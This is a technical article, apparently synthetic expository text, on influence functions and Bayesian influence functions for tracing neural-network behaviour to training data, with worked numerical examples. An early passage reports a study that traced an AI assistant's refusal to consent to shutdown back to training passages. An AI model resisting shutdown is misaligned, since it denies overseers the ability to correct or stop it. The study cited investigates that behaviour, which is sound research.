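# Bayesian influence functions: tracing model behaviour to training data by sampling a local posterior

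## Training-data attribution and the inverse Hessian

Training-data attribution estimates how individual training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by fitting the function to examples, such as labelled photographs for an image classifier or text for a language model. Every example leaves some trace in the final weights, but they contain no record of which examples led to which behaviour.

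Researchers trace model behaviour to training data for several reasons, such as finding mislabelled data, valuing a dataset, identifying the copyrighted source of an output, and learning whether a striking output is recitation or something more. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) took a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and searched for the training text that contributed most to the refusal. In a model with 810 million weights, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue. In a model with 52 billion weights, the top passages shared its theme, and the first was a scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the human crew to stay.

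In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted the Bayesian influence function, a recent attribution method, to individual trained networks. The method builds on the influence function, an older tool from robust statistics, and was motivated by the difficulty of applying that tool to neural networks.

### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions, an older tool, into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They framed attribution as a counterfactual question about how the model's predictions would change if a given training example had been missing, or had counted for slightly more or less. The direct way to find out is to change the data, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million examples takes a million training runs, and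 in practice more, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary from run to run. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that two runs on identical data can produce models that behave quite differently. A clean answer therefore needs an average over several runs for each change.

Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it. In one of Koh and Liang's tests, a simple model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children it had not seen. For one such error, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had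 a larger coefficient than the one that marked a patient as a child.

The loss of an example measures how badly the model does on it. For a language model, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. The gradient is the list of slopes of a loss, one for each weight, and training moves the weights against it in small steps. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes curvature, or how steeply the loss climbs in each direction as the weights move away from a low point. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. An observable is any number computed from the weights, usually the loss on a query, which is the example or output one wants to trace to the training data.

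### The classical formula

Suppose that training on $n$ examples has reached weights $w^*$ that minimise the total loss $L(w)=\sum_k \ell_k(w)$. Give example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the quantity to minimise becomes $L(w)+\epsilon\,\ell_i(w)$, and write $w^*(\epsilon)$ for the new minimum. The gradient vanishes at a minimum, so

$$\nabla L(w^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(w^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

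The implicit function theorem guarantees that, if the Hessian $H$ of $L$ at $w^*$ has an inverse, this equation defines $w^*(\epsilon)$ as a smooth function for small $\epsilon$. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ yields $H\,\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_i(w^*)=0$, and therefore

$$\frac{dw^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(w^*).$$

The chain rule carries this shift in the weights over to an observable $\phi$:

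$$\mathrm{IF}(i,\phi)=-\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(w^*).$$

This is the classical influence function. The gradient of $\ell_i$ measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a displacement of the weights, which is large in directions where the training loss has little curvature. The gradient of $\phi$ converts the displacement into a change in the observable. A negative influence means that upweighting the example lowers the observable, so if $\phi$ is a query's loss, the example helps with that query. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$, so the predicted change in the observable is minus the influence.

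Conventions differ between papers. Koh and Liang average the loss over examples, whereas the formula above sums it. Removing an example is then a step of $-1/n$, but the prediction is the same. Park and colleagues omit the minus sign, so high scores mark helpful examples when the observable is a loss.

The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum, that this minimum is the only one, and that the Hessian there has an inverse. Koh and Liang meet all three conditions by assuming the loss is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl with no flat bottom.

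A model with one weight illustrates the assumptions. Let its output be $w$ whatever the input, let the loss on an example with target $y$ be $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, and let the targets be 1, 2, 3 and 6. The summed loss has its minimum at the mean, $w^*=3$, and its Hessian is 4. The gradient for the example with target 6 is $-3$, so that example's influence on $w$ is $0.75$, and the formula predicts that removing it moves $w$ from 3 to 2.25. Removing it actually moves $w$ to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The prediction is off because the formula extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change, and dropping one example of four is a large change. In this model the predicted shift is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true one, so with a thousand examples the error is a tenth of a percent.

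The same example shows what happens when each assumption fails. If training stops early, at $w=2.5$, deleting the 6 and then training to the end lowers $w$ by 0.5, while keeping the 6 and training to the end raises it by 0.5. The shift from the stopped weights therefore mixes the effect of the example with the effect of further training. The formula evaluated at 2.5 predicts a fall of 0.875, which matches neither the fall of 0.5 nor the full difference of 1 between the two finished models. Uniqueness fails if the output is $w^2$ instead of $w$, which gives two equally good minima, near $1.73$ and $-1.73$. Extra weight on the 6 raises $w$ at the positive minimum and lowers it at the negative one, and a fresh training run might end at either. Invertibility fails if the output is still $w^2$ and 3 is subtracted from every target, so that the targets average zero. The minimum moves to $w=0$,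 where the curvature is zero and the formula divides by zero. The minimum does respond to extra weight on the largest target, but it moves like the square root of $\epsilon$, which has infinite slope at $\epsilon=0$, so no linear prediction exists.

### Why neural networks violate the assumptions

Neural networks multiply weights together, layer after layer. The smallest model with this feature has two weights and the output $w_1w_2$. With the targets 1, 2, 3 and 6 again, the loss is lowest wherever $w_1w_2=3$: at $(1,3)$, at $(3,1)$, and at every other point of a curve that runs off to infinity. The Hessian at $(1,3)$ is

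$$H=4\begin{pmatrix}9&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero. Moving along the curve costs nothing, so the matrix has a direction of zero curvature and no inverse. Upweight the example with target 6 and the whole curve shifts slightly outward, with every point on the new curve a minimum. The product $w_1w_2$ still has a definite response, 0.75 per unit of extra weight as before. The weight $w_1$ on its own has none, because the data do not settle where along the curve the model should sit.

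Real networks have the same slack in many places. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and output zero for negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) calls a model regular if different weights always give different probability distributions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution changes as the weights move, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. Murfet, Wei and colleagues showed in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) that feedforward ReLU networks fail both: the Fisher matrix is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, and the Hessian of the expected loss is degenerate at every setting that reproduces the true distribution. Singular learning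 theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies such models through the geometry of their sets of best weights. That geometry affects how much of the space near an optimum has low loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses the loss $a^2b^2$, which is lowest along two crossing lines. If $a$ and $b$ each run from $-1$ to 1, about 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001, compared with about 0.008% for the regular loss $a^2+b^2$. A formula that treats the trained weights as an isolated point at the bottom of a bowl leaves out almost all of these low-loss settings.

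The assumption that training has converged usually fails too. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves downward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, note that the formula is especially unstable at intermediate checkpoints, which is a problem for tracking influence over the course of training.

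### Damping

The standard remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to the Hessian and invert $H+\lambda I$ instead of $H$, where $\lambda$ is called the damping. If the Hessian has curvature $\sigma$ along some direction, the undamped formula multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by $1/\sigma$, and the damped formula multiplies it by $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$, damping barely changes the multiplier for a direction of curvature 100, but cuts it from 1,000 to about 91 for a direction of curvature 0.001. A perfectly flat direction, whose undamped multiplier is undefined, gets a multiplier of 100.

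Damping is also equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2$ to the loss, which keeps the weights near $w^*$, where training left them. In the model with output $w_1w_2$ at the point $(1,3)$, the penalty selects one minimum from the shifted curve, and the weights move at right angles to the old curve instead of sliding along it. The predicted response of the product is then $30/(40+\lambda)$, which is close to the correct 0.75 when $\lambda$ is tiny, 0.73 at $\lambda=1$ and only 0.375 at $\lambda=40$. The prediction therefore depends on the user's choice of $\lambda$, which the data do not determine.

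Koh and Liang tried damping on a convolutional image classifier with 2,616 weights. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite. With $\lambda=0.01$ on the average loss, the predicted changes in a test image's loss correlated at 0.86 with the changes they measured after removing each of the 100 most influential images and training further. This agreement is good, but the network was very small and the retraining started from the already trained weights. Later work found much weaker agreement on ordinary networks retrained from scratch, and Samyadeep Basu and colleagues concluded that influence estimates in deep learning are fragile.

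Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, took the disagreement apart. They split the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts: starting from the trained weights rather than from scratch, the pull of the damping term, weights that had not converged, the straight-line approximation, and error in solving the linear system. Starting point, damping and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap. The straight-line approximation and the solver, which are the only parts that one could call errors in the calculation, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that damped influence functions predict a different quantity rather accurately. They named it the proximal Bregman response function, and it is the minimiser of

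$$\sum_k D_k(w)+\epsilon\,\ell_i(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^s\|^2,$$

where $w^s$ is the trained checkpoint, converged or not, and $D_k(w)$ measures how far the model's output on example $k$ has drifted from its output at $w^s$. Both the drift terms and the penalty are zero at $w^s$ and never negative, so the checkpoint is a minimum by construction when $\epsilon=0$, and the implicit function theorem applies again. The result is the classical formula with $G+\lambda I$ in place of $H$. Here $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights. For the usual losses $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G+\lambda I$ always has an inverse.

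This reformulation is still the common practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, introduces it because the original formula performs poorly, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix for the same reasons. The reformulation predicts how the present model would shift to accommodate one more example while otherwise staying as it is. That may be enough for finding mislabelled images, but it is a weaker guide to how a capability arose. Grosse and colleagues, who adopt the reformulation, expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside a network, and they did not test how well it captures the course of training.

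### Approximating the inverse

Even a well-behaved Hessian would be too large to handle. For a model with a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries. One way to save computation is to compute the vector $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once per query, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Koh and Liang computed this vector with an iterative solver that needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. The solver can take thousands of iterations per query, and later methods mostly try to avoid that computation.

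EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with an approximation that is easy to invert. It treats the layers of the network as independent, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of two vectors: the inputs to the layer and the error signal that flows back into it. EK-FAC assumes that these are statistically independent, so the block splits into a small matrix for the inputs and another for the signals, whose inverses combine into the inverse of the block. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of nearly 17 million rows with two of about 4,100 rows each. The eigenvalue correction keeps the principal directions of the small matrices but remeasures the size of the gradients along each combined direction. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each of those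 measured values. The slowest step runs only once per model, and its result is reused for every query. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights, and found it about as accurate as the iterative solver and far faster, but they applied it only to the multilayer-perceptron layers and not to attention. Kreer and colleagues add that the independence assumptions cause errors that no amount of extra data will remove.

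In TRAK, Park and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights, so that the log-odds of the correct answer become a linear function of the weights. Training then resembles logistic regression with the per-example gradients as inputs. These gradients have as many entries as the network has weights, so TRAK shortens them by multiplying them by a random matrix that roughly preserves their dot products. It then applies a long-established formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. The formula also contains an inverse, but only of a matrix as wide as the shortened gradients. Park and colleagues note that one can derive the same estimator from influence functions with the Gauss–Newton matrix. TRAK then averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce differences due to chance, and finally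 sets small scores to zero. The handful of extra training runs is affordable for the image classifiers and modest language models in the original study, but much less so for a model that cost millions to train.

Plain gradient similarity ignores curvature and scores each training example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's gradient. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, identify this score as the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. It requires one gradient per example and no choice of damping. Koh and Liang showed the effect of omitting the inverse Hessian on a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image of a 7 came out as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7. With the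 full formula, many of the 7s came out as harmful. According to *Steering by Influence*, the correction favours influence specific to the concept at hand over directions that disturb the model broadly. A badly computed inverse can be worse than none, and Wang and colleagues cite public comparisons in which influence functions with the iterative solver did worse than the plain dot product.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and refines it with a few hundred steps of the iterative solver, using EK-FAC to rescale the problem so that flat directions converge about as fast as steep ones. Stopping the ordinary solver early has the same effect as extra damping, which suppresses flat directions most strongly. Those directions help make the scores useful, since the linear datamodelling score, which compares predictions with actual retraining, fell when Wang and colleagues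 discarded them. A better solver still cannot undo the damping set by the chosen $\lambda$. Some methods avoid assuming a converged minimum by differentiating through the training run itself. Kreer and colleagues use a single checkpoint but avoid the Hessian, estimating influence from the covariance of losses over many slightly altered copies of the weights.

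## The Bayesian influence function and the local posterior

The classical formula predicts how far the trained weights move when a training example counts for more in the loss. The Bayesian influence function (BIF) instead uses a probability distribution over weights, in which weights with lower training loss are more probable. It defines an example's influence on an observable as the rate at which the observable's average over this distribution changes as the example counts for more. The average can change smoothly even where the loss has many equally good minima or no curvature. The rate of change equals a covariance, which one can estimate from samples of the weights without inverting a matrix.

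### The covariance identity

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior $\pi(w)$, which expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that the model gives to the data, and rescaling so that the total is one, produces the posterior. If the loss of an example is minus the logarithm of its probability, the probability of the whole training set is $\exp(-\sum_k \ell_k(w))$. To study influence, give each example a count $a_k$, which need not be a whole number:

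$$p_a(w)=\frac{\pi(w)\,e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k(w)}}{Z(a)},\qquad Z(a)=\int \pi(w)\,e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k(w)}\,dw.$$

When every count is 1, $p_a$ is the ordinary posterior. A count of 0 deletes an example, and a count of 2 includes it twice. $\mathbb{E}_a[\phi]$ is the average of an observable $\phi$ under $p_a$. The BIF of example $i$ on $\phi$ is the derivative of this average with respect to the example's count $a_i$, evaluated where all counts are 1.

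To compute it, write the average as a ratio $N(a)/Z(a)$, where $N(a)$ is the integral for $Z(a)$ with an extra factor $\phi(w)$. The count $a_i$ appears only in the exponent, so differentiating brings down a factor $-\ell_i(w)$ in both integrals:

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial a_i}=-\int \phi\,\ell_i\,\pi\,e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k}\,dw,\qquad \frac{\partial Z}{\partial a_i}=-\int \ell_i\,\pi\,e^{-\sum_k a_k\ell_k}\,dw.$$

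Dividing either integral by $Z$ turns it into a posterior average. The quotient rule then gives

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi)=\frac{1}{Z}\frac{\partial N}{\partial a_i}-\frac{N}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{Z}\frac{\partial Z}{\partial a_i}=-\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\ell_i]+\mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i).$$

Slightly increasing the weight of example $i$ shifts probability from settings where its loss is above average to settings where it is below average. If the observable tends to be high where $\ell_i$ is high, its average falls and the BIF is negative. The product of averages comes from the change in $Z$. Without it, even a constant observable would appear to respond.

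When the observable is the example's own loss, the BIF is the negative of that loss's variance, so increasing an example's weight never raises its average loss. When the observable is the loss of a second example, swapping the two examples leaves the BIF unchanged.

The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which is valid when a single integrable function bounds the integrands for all counts near 1. It does not require the weights to be at a minimum, and it never differentiates the loss with respect to the weights.

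### A worked example

Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and outputs $w$. Its loss on target $y$ is $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$, the targets are 0, 1 and 5, and the prior is flat, with equal density at every $w$. The summed loss is $\tfrac32(w-2)^2+7$, so the posterior is normal with mean 2 and variance $1/3$.

How does extra count on the 5 change the average loss on the 0? Write $w=2+u$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance $1/3$. The two losses are

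$$\ell_0=2+2u+\tfrac12u^2,\qquad \ell_5=\tfrac92-3u+\tfrac12u^2.$$

The linear parts contribute $2\cdot(-3)\cdot\tfrac13=-2$ to the covariance. The quadratic parts contribute a quarter of the variance of $u^2$, or $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac29=\tfrac1{18}$. The linear and quadratic parts have zero covariance with each other because the distribution of $u$ is symmetric about zero. The covariance is therefore $-2+\tfrac1{18}\approx-1.944$, and the BIF is $+1.944$, so upweighting the 5 raises the expected loss on the 0.

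Reweighting the data directly gives the same number. With count $a$ on the 5, the posterior is normal with mean $(1+5a)/(2+a)$ and variance $1/(2+a)$, and the average loss on the 0 is half the sum of the squared mean and the variance. This average rises from 2.1667 at $a=1$ to 2.1861 at $a=1.01$, or about 1.943 per unit of count. The exact derivative at $a=1$ is $2-\tfrac1{18}$.

The 2 is the classical influence, and the $\tfrac1{18}$ has no classical counterpart. An extra observation narrows the posterior whatever its target, which lowers the average loss on every example. A training example with target 2, exactly at the mean, would have no classical influence, but its BIF on the loss of the example with target 0 would be $-\tfrac1{18}$.

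Both versions extrapolate linearly. Deleting the 5 lowers the average loss on the 0 by 1.79, while the predicted drop is 1.94.

### Origins in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians knew the covariance identity long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, prove a general form. If a log-density depends smoothly on a parameter, the derivative of any posterior average with respect to it is the posterior covariance between the averaged quantity and the derivative of the log-density. The parameter can belong to the prior or be the number of times an example is counted. They credit variants to Diaconis and Freedman (1986), Basu and colleagues (1996), Gustafson (1996), and Pérez and colleagues (2006).

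This literature, known as Bayesian robustness, studies how far a conclusion depends on the modeller's choices. Researchers usually already had samples from the posterior, drawn by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that explore a distribution by a random walk. The identity let them compute sensitivities from those samples instead of running the walk again for every change. Giordano and colleagues used the identity in the opposite direction. They took a fast approximation to the posterior that often gives good averages but poor covariances, and differentiated its averages to get better covariances.

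*The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance* (Giordano and Broderick, 2023) estimates how much a posterior average would vary if the data were collected again. The standard method, the bootstrap, draws many artificial datasets from the original one and runs the sampler on each. The infinitesimal jackknife needs only one run. It scores each of the $N$ data points by multiplying $N$ by the covariance between the quantity of interest and the point's log-likelihood, then computes the variance of these scores over the data.

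In the example with targets 0, 1 and 5, the scores for the weight $w$ are $-2$, $-1$ and $3$. Their variance is $14/3$, and dividing by the three data points gives 1.56 as the variance of the posterior mean under fresh data. The posterior's own variance is only 0.33, because the model assumes noise of variance 1 and the data are far more spread out. Statisticians were mainly attracted to the method because it works even when the model is wrong. *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends it to clustered data, where groups of observations are independent of each other but observations within a group are not.

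Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, collects the posterior covariances between the log-likelihoods of every pair of observations in a matrix $W$. Each entry is minus the BIF of one example on the loss of another. (Statisticians use log-likelihoods, which are negated losses, so their version of the identity has no minus sign.) For the targets 0, 1 and 5, the eigenvalues of $W$ are 4.67, 0.17 and 0, so almost all the shared variation follows one pattern, in which the loss on the 5 falls while the losses on the 0 and the 1 rise. Iba shows that keeping only the leading patterns of $W$ changes any covariance with an observable by a bounded amount. He also shows that for well-behaved models with much data, $W$ approximates a kernel that compares examples by their gradients.

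Iba also gives a second-order formula. The second derivative of a posterior average with respect to two counts is the posterior average of the product of three deviations from the mean, those of the observable and the two log-likelihoods. In the example, the second derivative with respect to the count of the 5 is about $-0.30$. Including the second-order term improves the predicted rise from doubling the 5, from 1.94 to 1.80 against a true rise of 1.74. It worsens the predicted fall from deleting the 5, from 1.94 to 2.09 against a true fall of 1.79. Adding terms to the expansion therefore may not improve the estimate when the change is as large as one example in three.

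Kreer and colleagues cite this work as the basis of their method. They say their new contributions are a version of the BIF that is local to one trained network and its application to large language models.

### Expansion into the classical formula

In the worked example, the BIF was the classical influence plus a small correction. The same holds more generally when the posterior is nearly normal. Suppose that $w^*$ is a minimum of the summed loss and that the Hessian $H$ there is invertible. With enough data, the posterior concentrates near $w^*$, where the loss is nearly quadratic. The Laplace approximation, a normal distribution with mean $w^*$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, then describes the posterior well.

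Now expand both the observable and the example's loss in powers of the displacement $\Delta=w-w^*$. Let $g_\phi$ and $g_i$ be their gradients at $w^*$, and $H_\phi$ and $H_i$ their Hessians. The linear terms have covariance $g_\phi^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Linear and quadratic terms have zero covariance by symmetry, as before. The quadratic terms contribute a trace, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Up to this point,

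$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,\phi)\approx -g_\phi^\top H^{-1}g_i-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(H_\phi H^{-1}H_iH^{-1}\right).$$

The leading term is the classical influence function. In the example, $g_\phi=2$, $g_i=-3$ and $H=3$, so the leading term is $+2$, and the trace term is $-\tfrac1{18}$. There are no other terms in this example because the losses are quadratic.

The Hessian of the summed loss grows in proportion to the number of examples $n$, so the classical term shrinks like $1/n$ and the trace term like $1/n^2$. In the example, the trace term is 2.8% of the classical one, and it would be 0.0028% with a thousand copies of each data point.

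For losses that are not quadratic, the trace is only part of the next term. The linear part of the observable also covaries with the cubic part of the loss, and that contribution shrinks at the same rate. The posterior is not exactly normal either. The expansion that Giordano and Broderick prove for posterior averages includes a third derivative of the average log-likelihood, which accounts for skew that a normal approximation leaves out. The two-term formula is useful mainly for showing that the covariance adds information about whether the observable and the example's loss have curvature in the same directions.

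### Why the expansion requires a regular model

The Laplace approximation fails if any direction at $w^*$ is flat, because the inverse Hessian is then infinite along that direction and no normal distribution has infinite variance. The proofs by Giordano and Broderick assume a unique best setting of the weights, a positive definite information matrix, four continuous derivatives, and a number of weights that stays fixed as the data grow. ReLU networks violate at least the first three. Their best setting is not unique because units can swap places without changing the network's function, Murfet and colleagues showed that their information matrix is degenerate, and a ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Kreer and colleagues say that the expansion does not hold for deep networks, and they present it to show how the BIF relates to the classical formula when both exist.

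The covariance identity does not depend on the expansion. For the model from the previous section with output $w^2$ and targets $-2$, $-1$, 0 and 3, the summed loss is $2w^4+7$. The curvature at the minimum $w=0$ is therefore zero, and the Laplace approximation fails because it requires inverting the curvature. The posterior under a flat prior is still well defined. It is proportional to $e^{-2w^4}$, with a single peak and thin tails. Increasing the count of the example with target 3 raises the output at the minimum by 0.75 per unit, but reducing the count leaves the output unchanged, since $w^2$ cannot go below zero. No single slope can describe both changes. The BIF of that example on the model's output, which averages over the posterior, is $+0.17$, between the two slopes.

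A well-defined score can still be inaccurate. The identity holds exactly for the posterior average, but a developer who retrains a network gets the result of a single run. That result agrees with the posterior average only to the extent that training behaves like drawing from a posterior, which is a separate question. Giordano and Broderick also argue that their variance estimate is in general inconsistent when the number of parameters grows with the data and the posterior over some of them stays wide, although it remained useful in their experiments.

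### The local posterior

Sampling from the full posterior of a large network is intractable, and someone who wants to explain one trained model usually cares about that model, not every network that fits the data. A flat prior can also fail to give a posterior at all. In the model with output $w_1w_2$ and targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, the valley of good weights follows a curve to infinity and narrows so slowly that the likelihood has an infinite integral. A posterior therefore exists only if the prior constrains the weights.

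Kreer and colleagues take a remedy from *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They replace the prior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights $w^*$. The result is the local posterior:

$$p_\gamma(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\bar L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),\qquad \bar L(w)=\frac1n\sum_k\ell_k(w).$$

The localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how tightly the distribution is concentrated around the trained weights. Without the loss term, the distribution would be normal, and each weight would vary around its trained value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma=10{,}000$. In a network with two million weights, this gives a typical distance of about 14 from the trained weights. A loss equal to minus the log-probability of a label or word is never negative, so the unnormalised density is at most a constant times the normal density above. Its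 integral is therefore finite for any network, wherever training stopped.

The effective sample count $n\beta$ sets how heavily the average training loss weighs against this tie. With $\beta=1$, it equals the number of training examples, and each example counts in full, as in the ordinary posterior. Kreer and colleagues tune $n\beta$ as a single number and choose values far below $n$. They justify this by arguing that training in many small steps need not extract as much from $n$ examples as a Bayesian calculation would, and that a lower $\beta$ gives a coarser view of the loss landscape.

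The local BIF is minus the covariance of the example's loss and the observable under the local posterior. Each example's loss is multiplied by $\beta$ in the exponent of this posterior, so the observable's actual response to increasing an example's weight is $\beta$ times the local BIF. This factor is the same for all examples and does not change their ranking, but it is needed to estimate the size of an effect.

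To leading order, localisation does the same work as damping, since both penalise distance from $w^*$ in the same way. Let $\bar H$ be the Hessian of the average loss at $w^*$, and suppose that $w^*$ is a minimum. The Laplace approximation then gives the local posterior the covariance $(n\beta\bar H+\gamma I)^{-1}$, and the expansion gives

$$\mathrm{BIF}_\gamma(i,\phi)\approx-g_\phi^\top\left(n\beta\bar H+\gamma I\right)^{-1}g_i=-\frac{1}{n\beta}\,g_\phi^\top\Big(\bar H+\frac{\gamma}{n\beta}I\Big)^{-1}g_i.$$

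The last expression is the damped influence function, up to a constant factor, with damping $\gamma/n\beta$ on the Hessian of the average loss.

The two methods give different scores at a checkpoint that has not converged. Suppose the earlier model, with output $w$ and targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, is stopped at $w=2.5$, with $\gamma=1$ and $n\beta=4$. The local posterior is normal with mean 2.9 and variance 0.2, and the BIF of the 6 on the output is 0.62. The minimiser of the loss plus the penalty also moves at a rate of 0.62 as the 6 counts for slightly more in the loss. The damped formula gives 0.70 because it uses the gradient at 2.5. Bae and colleagues handled unconverged weights by changing the objective so that the checkpoint became its minimum. The local posterior keeps the real training loss, so its mean moves towards lower loss, here from 2.5 to 2.9. The BIF therefore describes weights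 somewhat better trained than the checkpoint.

### A degenerate example

Suppose a model's output is $w_1w_2$, its training targets are $+1$ and $-1$, and training ended at the origin. The summed loss is $(w_1w_2)^2+1$, so every point on the two axes is a minimum, including the origin. The observable is the output, and we want to know how it responds when the $+1$ example counts more in the loss.

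At the origin, the gradients of each loss and of the output are zero, and so is the Hessian of the summed loss. The damped formula therefore multiplies two zero vectors by the inverse of $\lambda I$ and returns exactly 0, whatever the damping. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix instead gives the same result, because that matrix is also zero at the origin.

The data do affect the output. When the $+1$ has count $1+\epsilon$, the best output is the weighted mean of the targets, $\epsilon/(2+\epsilon)$, which rises by about 0.5 per unit of $\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$. The weights move along the diagonal in proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$ to produce this output, so a linear formula fails, as it did in the model with output $w^2$.

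For the BIF, set $\gamma=10$ and $n\beta=2$. With two examples, $\beta=1$, so each example's loss has full weight. The loss on the $+1$ is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2)^2-w_1w_2+\tfrac12$. Flipping the sign of $w_1$ flips the sign of the output and leaves the local posterior unchanged, so the squared term has zero covariance with the output. The BIF is therefore the variance of $w_1w_2$. If the weights were subject only to the pull toward the origin, each would have variance 0.1 and their product would have variance 0.01. The training loss reduces the variance of the product slightly, to 0.0093. The BIF therefore has the right sign but is less than a fiftieth of the true response of 0.5.

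Nearly all of this score comes from the trace term of the expansion, which is $+0.01$. The output and the loss on the $+1$ have no slope at the origin, but they curve in opposite directions along the diagonals. The BIF can therefore detect a connection between an example and a behaviour that gradients at the trained weights miss.

The BIF is small because the penalty is strong. With a penalty of strength $\gamma=10$ around the origin, the weights that minimise the penalised loss do not move until $\epsilon$ exceeds 10. The damped formula is thus correct about the penalised minimum, but the penalty makes that minimum a poor guide to retraining. Weakening the penalty brings the BIF closer to the true response of 0.5, but only slowly. The BIF is 0.18 at $\gamma=1$, 0.35 at $\gamma=0.1$ and 0.41 at $\gamma=0.01$. Giving the data more weight has the same effect. With $\gamma$ kept at 10 and $n\beta$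 raised to 200, the BIF is again 0.18, after multiplying the covariance by $\beta=100$.

### The curvature threshold

The ratio $\gamma/n\beta$ determines how much the loss landscape's curvature affects the score. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, write the leading term of the covariance as a sum over the eigenvectors of the Hessian. For each eigenvector, they multiply the two gradients' components along it and weight the product by $1/(n\beta h+\gamma)$, where $h$ is the curvature of the average loss in that direction. Gradients with no eigenvector directions in common therefore have zero covariance at this order. Like Kreer and colleagues, they offer the decomposition as geometric intuition, not as a strict result for neural networks.

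When $h$ is much larger than $\gamma/n\beta$, the training loss determines the weight, which falls as $1/h$, as in the classical formula. When $h$ is much smaller, the tie to the trained weights dominates, and the weight is close to $1/\gamma$ regardless of curvature. If nearly all the directions that matter lie below this threshold, the leading term becomes $-1/\gamma$ times the dot product of the two gradients, which is gradient similarity.

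The threshold is $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which can be calculated from the settings Kreer and colleagues published. For an image classifier with about two million weights, trained on the small labelled photographs of CIFAR-10, they used $\gamma=10{,}000$ and $n\beta=200$, so the threshold is a curvature of 50. For word-level attribution in Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, they used $\gamma=7{,}000$ and $n\beta=2{,}000$, so the threshold is 3.5. The table shows the weight of a direction as a share of the weight of a perfectly flat one, calculated from these settings under the Laplace approximation rather than measured on the networks.

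| Curvature of the average loss | CIFAR-10 run | Pythia-2.8B run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 91% | 41% |
| 50 | 50% | 7% |
| 500 | 9% | 0.7% |

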